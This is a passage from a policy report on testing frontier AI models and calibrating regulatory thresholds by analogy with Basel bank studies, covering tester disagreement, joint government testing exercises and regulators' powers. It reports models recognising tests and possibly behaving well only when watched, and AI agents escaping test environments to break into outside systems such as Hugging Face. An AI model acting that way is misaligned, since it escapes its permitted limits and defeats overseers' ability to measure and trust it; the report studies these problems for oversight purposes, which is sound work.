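|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 19 | 57 | 38 |
| B | 44 | 26 | 65 | 45 |
| C | 52 | 28 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 34 | 77 | 56 |
| E | 61 | 44 | 81 | 62 |
| Model's average | 50.4 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 50.2 |

The regulator can now split every score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + tester effect + remainder

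Tester E, for example, reported a score of 44 for Model Y. The overall average is 50.2, Model Y averages 20 points below it, and tester E averages 11.8 points above it, so the expected score is 42 and the remainder is 2. Across the whole table, the tester effects have a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and the remainders have one of only 1.7. Nearly all the disagreement about any one model therefore comes from how the testers work.

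The remaining variation comes partly from chance and partly from a tester's method suiting one model. To separate the two, each tester repeats the test on the same model without changing anything. The variation between repeats is due to chance.

All five testers rank the models in the same order, much as banks in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier. All five also pass Model Y and fail Model Z. The result depends on the tester's method only for Model X, which is close to the pass threshold.

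The regulator then writes a common protocol that fixes the model version, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring. The five testers run Model X again and get 49, 51, 52, 53 and 54. The standard deviation falls from 9.4 to 1.9, but one tester still passes the model. No protocol can prevent such disagreement for a model so near the threshold.

The improvement lets the regulator set a higher line. If it wants a single tester to have only about a 2% chance of clearing a model whose true score is 50, it has to set the line about two standard deviations below 50. With the first set of results, the line would be at 31, so low that even Model Y would be on the edge of failing. With the common protocol, it can be at 46.

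This calculation assumes that the testers' scores centre on the true value, but testers can agree on a wrong score. Tester E got the model to complete 61 tasks, a total no one reached under the common protocol, and only the transcripts can show why. If E succeeded because it allowed more attempts, as a patient criminal would, the protocol now understates the danger, and the regulator should copy E's method. If E's model found the answers online, or E graded generously, the protocol correctly excluded those results.

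### What governments found when they tested together

Small versions of this study already exist. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, has run three joint exercises, focusing on method more than on the safety of particular models.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the percentage scores they recorded on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

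| Institute | Maths, first result | Maths, after debugging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore and the United States used the same eight worked examples in the maths prompt, but Singapore's first result implied almost three times as many errors. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

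The model scored higher on the American team's reading test because the team had told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. There was no bug to fix, and the institutes saw value in reporting the range of results. They also concluded that testers should register their methods in advance and agree on how to report negative results. Only the American team ran the last test, which measured ability across 14 languages, and the model did best in English.

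The network knew that the maths and reading tests were too easy to separate good models. The exercise is therefore a weak guide to how large disagreements would be on hard tests, though it is a good guide to what causes them.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise the network ran in early 2025. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages about harms such as privacy breaches and violent crime. Speakers of each language and another AI model judged whether the responses were acceptable. The human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the differences affected the results.

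The AI judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The human judges also sometimes changed their minds when they reread a response. Canadian judges found that a prompt meant to test copyright violations did not do so in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs of each test, clearer guidance on borderline cases and more varied human judges.

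The network's largest exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of the exercise's two parts, Singapore tested two models as agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. On average, people judged that one model acted safely in 46% of cases and the other in 23%. The best result for any category in the earlier exercise, where models only had to answer, was about 99%.

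Two AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Such errors can shift a score substantially if most of them run in one direction. If an AI judge graded the model with a true pass rate of 46% and got 23% of cases wrong, 18% too leniently and 5% too strictly, it would report a pass rate of 59% (46 + 18 − 5), which is above a 50% threshold instead of below it. In the exercise, the AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin.

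People also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The answer determines whether a completed task is a pass or a fail, so a regulator would have to settle such cases before the trial.

### The hacking tests

In the other part of the agent exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. The choice of tasks affected the results most. Under the standard settings, Model E solved about 68% of the easier set, Intercode, and about 11% of the harder one, Cybench. A rule that sets a pass mark therefore needs to name the test it applies to.

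Most of the settings the institutes varied made little difference. New instructions did not help, and doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. Discrepancies like this are a reason to collect the raw logs in a trial as well as the write-ups.

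Seah and colleagues also found signs of technical faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions were to open a file that did not exist under that name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A broken hacking task produces a low score that looks like evidence of safety, whereas a broken spreadsheet in a capital study tends to stop a bank from answering.

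Seah and colleagues' statistical model split the results by AI model, task, temperature and other settings, but not by the institute that ran the test. Each institute varied different settings, so any effect of the tester would have been hard to separate from the effect of the settings. None of the other exercises had several testers each run the same test on several models. The maths exercise had three testers but only one model, and Singapore ran most of the tests for the others. The effect of the tester, which a regulator most needs to know, has therefore not been measured.

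The network has since tried to set common methods. It took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports a joint test by two members, Korea and Singapore, of whether agents could finish ordinary multi-step jobs without leaking data.

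The first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), advises testers to score every model the same way. But it says that identical prompts can be a mistake when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may fail with another. The protocol for the hypothetical hacking test should therefore fix the tasks, scoring and budget but let testers write their own prompts, provided they record what they tried.

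The guidance covers tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers testers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. A mandate aimed at dangerous models would need these tests most.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Testers who grade every transcript the same way can still report different scores because, as NAAIMES notes, the way they combine repeated tries changes what a test measures. Suppose a model gets each question right 95% of the time, independently on each try. It scores about 95% with one try per question, but about 77% (0.95^5) if a question counts only when all five tries are right.

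A rule that counts any success raises a model's score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. If it gets ten tries and needs to succeed only once, its chance is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). Real models also vary between attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others.

The right rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on the danger. A criminal can keep trying until an attack works, so a test of hacking ability should count any success within a realistic number of attempts. A company that lets an agent handle customers' data needs it to behave safely every time. If a mandate does not say which rule applies, developers can choose whichever gives them the better verdict.

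The number of tasks also limits what a score can prove. NAAIMES advises testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and take the final score from a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total. That stops testers from tailoring prompts to the answers, but it leaves few tasks for the score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a quarter of them is ten. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on ten randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of 16 points:

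√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.16

To reduce that to two points, the regulator would need about 625 tasks in the final set. Comparing testers would not reveal this problem if they all used the same ten tasks, because a lucky or unlucky selection would affect them equally.

The tasks also have to be new to the model, because published ones may have been in its training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform from NIST, the US standards agency, that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas, which is a step towards a common hidden test.

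### Models that recognise the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Impact studies in banking offer no guidance on this, because a loan stays the same whether or not the bank is taking part in a study.

In the agent exercise, at least two of one model's English runs and five of the other's showed signs that the model suspected a test. One agent, asked to invent an identity for a US social security application, did so while urging users to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". This suspicion may have made the model look worse than it is, because it might have refused a request it believed was real. The more common worry is that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

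A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so, so a transcript that does not mention a test is weak evidence that the model did not suspect one. NAAIMES calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open research question. It advises testers to report any awareness a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always change its behaviour, but if it does, the test can understate how often it misbehaves. In a hypothetical case, a tester runs 500 scenarios, and the model suspects a test in 480 of them. It misbehaves in five of those 480 (about 1%) and in two of the other 20 (10%). The tester reports seven failures in 500, or 1.4%, but the rate in ordinary use, where the model suspects nothing, could be 10%. The 10% estimate rests on only two failures, so the tester would find it hard to defend.

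This undermines a trial run, and adding more testers would not fix it. All five could report exactly 1.4% to the regulator and all be wrong by a factor of seven. The next model may also be better at recognising tests, which would make a pass line calibrated on the current generation easier to pass without any improvement in safety.

Tests of ability are less affected by whether a model believes it is being tested, because a success is hard to fake. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model may have held back or the tester may have used poor prompts. A regulator can therefore rely more on a result that shows a dangerous ability than on one that doesn't.

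A trial can measure part of the problem if the regulator has testers run the same scenarios in both an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, then report the difference. Realistic settings are hard to build. For example, Seah and colleagues' simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the ordinary search commands that agents tried to use. They recommend more realistic tasks and tools, partly to make models less likely to notice a simulation. If results still differ sharply between the two settings, the regulator should not base a pass line on that test.

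### What testers can see

The protocol must also specify what access testers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information and little time. They note that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The code does give examples, which according to the Future of Life Institute's summary include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

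In autumn 2026 two developers voluntarily went beyond this. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

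These arrangements would allow most of the study described above. Four evaluators at OpenAI could each run the same test on one model, and METR could run it on models from both companies. Employee-like access would also let a tester compare its results from a model's public version with those from the version without safeguards, and so measure how much the access changes the results. But with only METR working at both companies, the regulator could not tell whether a difference in results came from the companies' models or from a quirk in METR's method. At least one more evaluator would have to work at both.

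The evaluators in a trial may not be independent enough. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. A regulator running a trial needs those disagreements most, and if a developer could remove them as confidential, the record would not show the tester effect. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to make this access produce useful results.

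### A pass line or a duty to report

A trial can show that a score of 50 is repeatable, but not that models become dangerous at 50. Similarly, the Basel studies could measure whether capital went up or down, but not whether banks had enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that regulators and companies discuss how much risk is acceptable and use the answer to help set limits on capability, which is easier to measure than risk. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

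This favours starting with a duty to report. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends broad principles at first, with close supervision, and more specific rules over time. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. One reason the paper gives for waiting is that regulators have limited expertise and information. A trial run with several testers would supply some of both.

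The argument against waiting is that reporting alone does not stop a release. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Under a reporting duty, the AI Office would at best have learned of it sooner.

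The better choice depends on the type of test. For tests of ability, a pass line is defensible once testers using a common protocol differ by only a few points. The regulator can add a margin on each side of the line, here two standard deviations, so that a model scoring below 46 passes, one scoring above 54 fails, and anything in between goes to a second tester. Under the common protocol, all five testers would have sent Model X to a second tester. Using their own methods, two would have passed it, two would have failed it, and only one would have sent it on. Testers will still disagree about models near 46 or 54, but that will usually lead to one more test rather than a wrong release.

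The cost is modest. If 20 new models a year each need an €80,000 test and a quarter of them need a second, the total is €2 million a year. Having five testers examine every model would cost €8 million.

For now, the regulator should require developers only to report on behavioural tests, giving the score, the protocol and how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested. A minimum passing score would reward developers whose models are best at recognising tests, and the regulator could not distinguish those models from safe ones.

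The trial can also show whether a threshold would change what developers do. The French institute in the network advises evaluators to decide first which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Before the test, a regulator could ask each developer what it would do at a score of 45 and at a score of 55. If the two answers are the same, the developer either already has the safeguards or does not believe the test measures a real danger, and the regulator should find out which.

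Any threshold would have to specify the protocol version as well as the score. The budget of 2.5 million tokens was ample for the two models in the hacking tests, but UK AISI warns that a limit set too low could understate what more capable models can do. If a regulator kept the old budget, newer models would pass because testers had stopped them too early, so the regulator would have to repeat the trial as models improve.

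## Who would run an AI study, and could it keep pace

A regulator that has to repeat its trial as models improve needs developers to take part every time, even if they expect a bad result. The Basel Committee managed this without any legal power over banks, because its members had that power in their own countries and few banks had reason to annoy their own supervisor by refusing.

### Who can demand answers

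Most of the government bodies that test AI models have no such powers.

| Body | What it can demand from firms | What depends on their cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee and its member supervisors | Records and inspections, through the national supervisors | The effort a bank puts into a study |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, corrective measures | Probably, calculations under a draft rule |
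| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing | All testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | All testing |
| International network of testing bodies | Nothing | Any joint test of a model that is not public |

The EU comes closest to the position of a bank supervisor. According to Gao, the AI Office can evaluate models, request a developer's documents and order it to correct problems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as adding that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

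These powers may not cover an impact study. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents that the Act already requires and other information it needs to check compliance. A recount of a developer's training compute under a draft definition probably falls into neither category, so the Commission would have to rely on voluntary cooperation or ask lawmakers for a power to collect data for revising the rules. Even so, a developer would hesitate to refuse a request from the same office that can inspect and fine it.

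The EU's reach is also weakest over models that developers use only internally, and a study of a compute threshold would have to include those models. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, notes that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside formal regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office has already questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations, and legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

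Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models took about 100 people.

Testing in the United States is voluntary by design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the executive order behind the current scheme, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or pre-approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before selected "trusted partners" get access. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which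 models qualify.

The secrecy would harm a study more than the lack of compulsion would, because outsiders could not use the results to argue about the next draft, as critics of Basel II did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the American standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Several of them could also test the same model to show how far their results differ. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released the framework it finalised in August.

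CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Mehta notes that it has no mandate to require incident reports or enforce anything, and that the government shifted its focus to standards and innovation in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has more experience of running tests with other countries, but the British government set it up without statutory powers, and it works by agreement with developers.

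The international network that the UK coordinates looks most like the Basel Committee, since it also consists of national bodies and has no authority of its own. But most of its members, unlike Basel's, cannot compel anyone in their own countries. Its joint tests have mostly used open models, which anyone can download, so they reveal little about whether a developer would cooperate when it expected a bad result. A workable arrangement would have the network write the common protocol and compare the results, while the AI Office uses its position to bring developers in. This would leave the country where most of the leading developers are based without its own supervisor in the study.

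### American plans to collect evidence first

The American bill closest to a QIS is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause incidents, according to the AGORA database's entry on the bill. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Policy Soup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for refusing as at least $1 million a day.

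Each year the department would recommend to Congress how the government should oversee advanced AI, so lawmakers would have test data before they wrote permanent rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that a duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, is already regulation in practice and would certainly grow. That may be right, but a study needs the duty because the developers whose models would score worst would otherwise have the most reason to stay out.

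The bill is weaker in other ways. It provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to take staff from other work. It also starts with tests instead of a draft rule. Congress would learn what the models can do, but not which of them a given threshold would cover or what compliance would cost. Congress could fix this cheaply by asking the department to apply two or three candidate rules to every model it tests and report the results side by side.

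The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote after AI agents hacked into outside systems. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and Trump dismissed the danger.

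Other senators sought permanent rules from the start. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks over a duty to prevent catastrophic risks and a government power to stop a release. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That month, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

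A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office puts an evaluation programme inside a much larger bill that also covers children's safety online. A trial bundled this way is harder to pass because it has to wait for agreement on the rest of the bill.

### A study with six participants

QIS 5 covered 382 banks. The number of AI developers in a study would depend on how far from the frontier it went. In September, Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with the most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests for information to more than 30 companies.

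With so few firms, one return can change the average substantially. Suppose five developers report that a draft rule would add 2% to the cost of a model, and a sixth reports 14%. The average is 4%. If the sixth firm's true figure is also 2%, its exaggeration has doubled the average. The same exaggeration by one of 382 banks would raise their average by only 0.03 percentage points. The median is 2% whether or not the sixth firm exaggerated, so it would also hide a real increase of 14%. A regulator with six returns should investigate each one rather than rely on the average or the median.

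Counting models instead of developers helps less than it appears to. Six developers with seven models each would give 42 returns, but a company tends to count compute and run tests in the same way for all its models. Statisticians adjust for this kind of overlap:

effective number = models ÷ (1 + (models per developer − 1) × correlation)

If results for models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8, the 42 returns carry about as much information as seven independent ones (42 ÷ 5.8).

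Anonymity is also harder to protect when there are only a few developers. Suppose a regulator publishes the average size of three developers' largest training runs as 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer A knows that its own run was 1 × 10^26, so the other two add up to 5 × 10^26. If developer B has told investors that its run was 2 × 10^26, A can work out that C's was 3 × 10^26. In a study of 382 firms, a firm that subtracted its own figure would learn only the combined total of the other 381.

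Collecting data from rival developers raises a competition-law concern, because rivals can use one another's costs and plans to coordinate. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies treated surveys among competing health-care providers as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure and none of them accounted for more than a quarter of it. Other industries used the same test as a guide. A study of three frontier developers would fail it, and a study of six would fail it on any figure where one developer accounted for more than a quarter. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidance, so companies are less certain about what is allowed. Data about an AI model may also still be commercially sensitive after three months.

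A study run by a regulator is safer than an industry survey, because developers send their figures to an official and not to each other. The regulator can still reveal those figures through what it publishes. It should never release developers' answers about models they plan to train, even as an average. It could ask developers in advance to let it publish, under their own names, anything else that is not a trade secret, such as test scores and the protocol used to produce them. Independent assessors could see the confidential data and report whether the figures support the regulator's choice of threshold.

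Mehta raises a different worry about confidentiality, that a government might misuse the data for surveillance or to punish companies that fall out of favour. The paper proposes limiting by law what officials may do with the data, leaving model weights out of the reports, and requiring lawmakers to renew the scheme periodically. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require companies to submit the weights, but a regulator needs only compute records and test results to calibrate a threshold.

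A small group also gives each member more bargaining power. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models to the American government, while Meta had not yet joined. If one of six developers stays out of a voluntary study, the sample loses a sixth of its firms, and the regulator may soften the draft to persuade it to join. Six companies can also agree on a common position more easily than hundreds of banks, whose interests diverged over Basel II.

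### Seven months is a long time

QIS 2.5 took about seven months from launch to published results, and QIS 4 took sixteen. The existing loans in those studies changed slowly, but developers now replace their leading AI models within months. If the largest training run keeps growing four to five times a year, it would more than double during a study as long as QIS 2.5 and grow six to nine times during one as long as QIS 4.

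Mehta says AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, compared with several years for credit. Developers' own safety policies also change quickly. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.3 by late May. A study of how far developers already met a draft rule could therefore be out of date before the regulator had checked the returns.

Much of the time in the banking studies was spent on work other than the calculations. After banks sent in their QIS 4 returns, the agencies took about 13 months to check them and publish a summary. An AI regulator would have fewer returns to check. If developers had a month to answer, testers six weeks to run the tests, and officials six weeks to check and publish the results, a round would take four months, and the largest training run would still grow by more than half in that time.

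Findings about definitions and methods would stay valid much longer than the numbers in thresholds or pass marks. If a study shows that a counting rule misses distilled models, or that AI judges are too lenient, the next generation of models will not make that finding obsolete. A regulator should therefore use full rounds to settle definitions and methods, and update the numbers between rounds with a published formula, such as a fixed fraction of recent large training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to plan for changing a threshold's metric as well as its value.

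The regulator could also collect returns continuously. Each time a developer released a model, it would file its compute under the current and draft definitions, along with its scores under the draft tests. The regulator could then publish a twice-yearly summary, like the one banks now get, without launching a separate study. Testing would still be under time pressure. Under the American order, officials have at most 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, so several testers would have to work at the same time or finish after release.

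### Binding a simple rule first

The main answer to the problem of speed is to bind developers to a simple rule immediately while testing a refined one. Banks' parallel runs worked this way. For AI, the interim rule would contain duties that do not need precise calibration, such as notifying the regulator of large models, keeping compute records, reporting incidents and giving testers access. Developers would at the same time file calculations under the refined rule, without legal consequences.

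Model F, one of the six invented models from the threshold study, is an example of what a regulator would learn. If the interim rule sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for all training and the trial rule also counts inherited compute, F appears in the returns as a capable model outside the binding rule. The regulator can then change the definition, but until it does, F's developer has no extra duties unless the regulator can designate the model individually, as in the EU.

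An interim rule has to be lawful as well as simple. The EU already has one. In the United States, California's law could serve as the interim rule, and New York's could after January, though officials cannot adjust the threshold in either law. A federal interim rule would have to pass Congress, which has not yet voted on a bill to collect evidence.

Interim rules also tend to outlive their purpose, as the American parallel run did. An expiry date would help, but what happens on that date affects how much effort developers put into the study. If the rule lapses, a developer that dislikes regulation gains by stalling the study. If a broad rule stays in force until the study supports a narrower one, developers that expect to fall outside the narrower rule have a reason to produce good data, but also a reason to slant it.

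The objection that a reporting duty does not stop a dangerous release applies to an interim rule too. Even Basel I, though crude, required banks to hold capital against losses. Schuett and colleagues partly anticipate the problem by calling for an urgent increase in regulators' capacity and accepting that some requirements could be specific rules from the start. These should include the power to block or withdraw a model in an emergency, which the AI Office already has.

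### The partial trials so far

Governments have tried some of these steps separately. In the summer of 2024, the OECD piloted a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct on advanced AI. Companies filled in a draft questionnaire and commented on it. The OECD launched a revised version in February 2025 and published the first reports, from about 20 organisations, in April.

The pilot was a good test of the form. It asked companies to describe how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and they could say where a question was unclear or repeated another. It produced no figures for calibrating a rule, because there was no rule to calibrate and most answers were descriptions. Participation was voluntary, so a company that does little testing could stay out. An AI study could test its workbook in the same way before the main round. A similar test might have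 spared the Basel Committee from sending out a corrected workbook during QIS 3.

The EU's general-purpose AI duties applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. This gap superficially resembles the observation period for the bank liquidity rules, but that period had a common reporting format and a date for revising the rule. The AI Act required developers to notify the Commission of models above its threshold, but it did not require them to calculate which models other thresholds would cover, and it scheduled no revision for the end of the one-year gap.

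The AI Office began its enforcement period by requesting information. According to Bot Mutiny, the office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the hacking incidents were insufficient. A standard return during the first year could not have enabled the office to foresee those incidents, but it would have provided comparable records of each developer's testing and security.

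Other delays in AI law have been simple postponements. The EU has moved its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were late, and Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact points, which were due the previous August. Postponement alone will not produce the data, but the extra 16 and 12 months leave enough time for a QIS of several rounds, since these rules cover hundreds of firms and the products change more slowly than frontier models.

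South Korea took a middle course, putting its law into force in January 2026 and promising not to impose fines for at least a year. How useful that year is depends on whether officials record where companies struggle and then change the decree.

Grace periods also work poorly for products that change quickly. EU rules require AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks from August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Those four months are a large part of the life of a product updated every few months. The grace period is longer for general-purpose models released before August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. By then they will have replaced most of those models. A grace period for AI should end at a developer's next major release if that comes before the calendar date.

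### Mehta's proposal to borrow from Basel III

Mehta proposes more than a trial and adapts six parts of Basel III to AI. Capital buffers become extra testing and controls for riskier models. The stricter tier for the largest banks becomes a stricter tier for the most important AI companies. Countercyclical buffers, which rise during credit booms, become requirements that tighten when capabilities advance quickly. The other three are public disclosure, plans for shutting systems down safely, and regulators with their own technical staff. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, and it would start as a voluntary pilot.

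Three measures would set the buffers. The one closest to risk-weighted assets is effective compute-at-risk:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model with 10^26 FLOP, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 4 × 10^25. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta adds a minimum reach for highly capable models.

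The second measure adds up the hours experts spend attacking the model, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team has full access to the model's internals and as 200 if it can only send the model questions. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Scores for autonomy and reach are judgements, like a bank's loss estimates. If one assessor gives a model 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for reach, and another gives it 0.9 and 0.6, the second result is three times the first. Mehta expects companies to game the scores and proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard one. These measures would limit gaming only if trained assessors applied the tables consistently. A benchmarking exercise in which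 assessors score the same few cases could check that before anyone attached a requirement to the score.

Mehta's validation plan mainly tests the emergency response. Teams would stage incidents, such as an insider stealing from an AI company, and measure how quickly the system sorted the report, how long the intruder went undetected and how many companies adopted the fix. The results would help set the size of the buffers. A separate pilot at one company would try out the scoring of autonomy and reach. Staged incidents are a sensible way to test the emergency response, but they provide little evidence about whether a buffer of a given size is enough, and a pilot at one company cannot show how much companies would differ. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta presents the measures as estimates for a pilot to calibrate or refute.

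Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can look for a loan missing from the accounts. AI capability has no equivalent equation. Compute is the nearest substitute because chips, electricity and cloud use leave records, but two models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities.

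No market continuously reprices the risk of an AI company's models. In Germany, loan interest rates and later defaults showed that banks' risk estimates were too low. A regulator checking a developer's claim that a model is safe has neither source of evidence and would have to rely more on independent testers.

Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers could look rigorous, and so give false assurance, when the measures are estimates built on estimates and the proposed American host agency is reluctant to enforce anything. Mehta replies that the scheme copies what Basel's tools do, not their exact form, and that the pilot will test the measures. That is reasonable as long as no one relaxes an existing safeguard because of a score before the pilot has finished.

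The last difference is in what regulators can do when a rule fails. If they set bank capital too low, a central bank can still lend to banks in a panic, at great cost. Mehta notes that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. The EU's power to recall a model works when the developer runs it on its own servers, but the EU cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Developers lose money and time under an interim rule that is too strict until the trial corrects it, but a rule that is too lax could permit harm that no later recalibration would undo.
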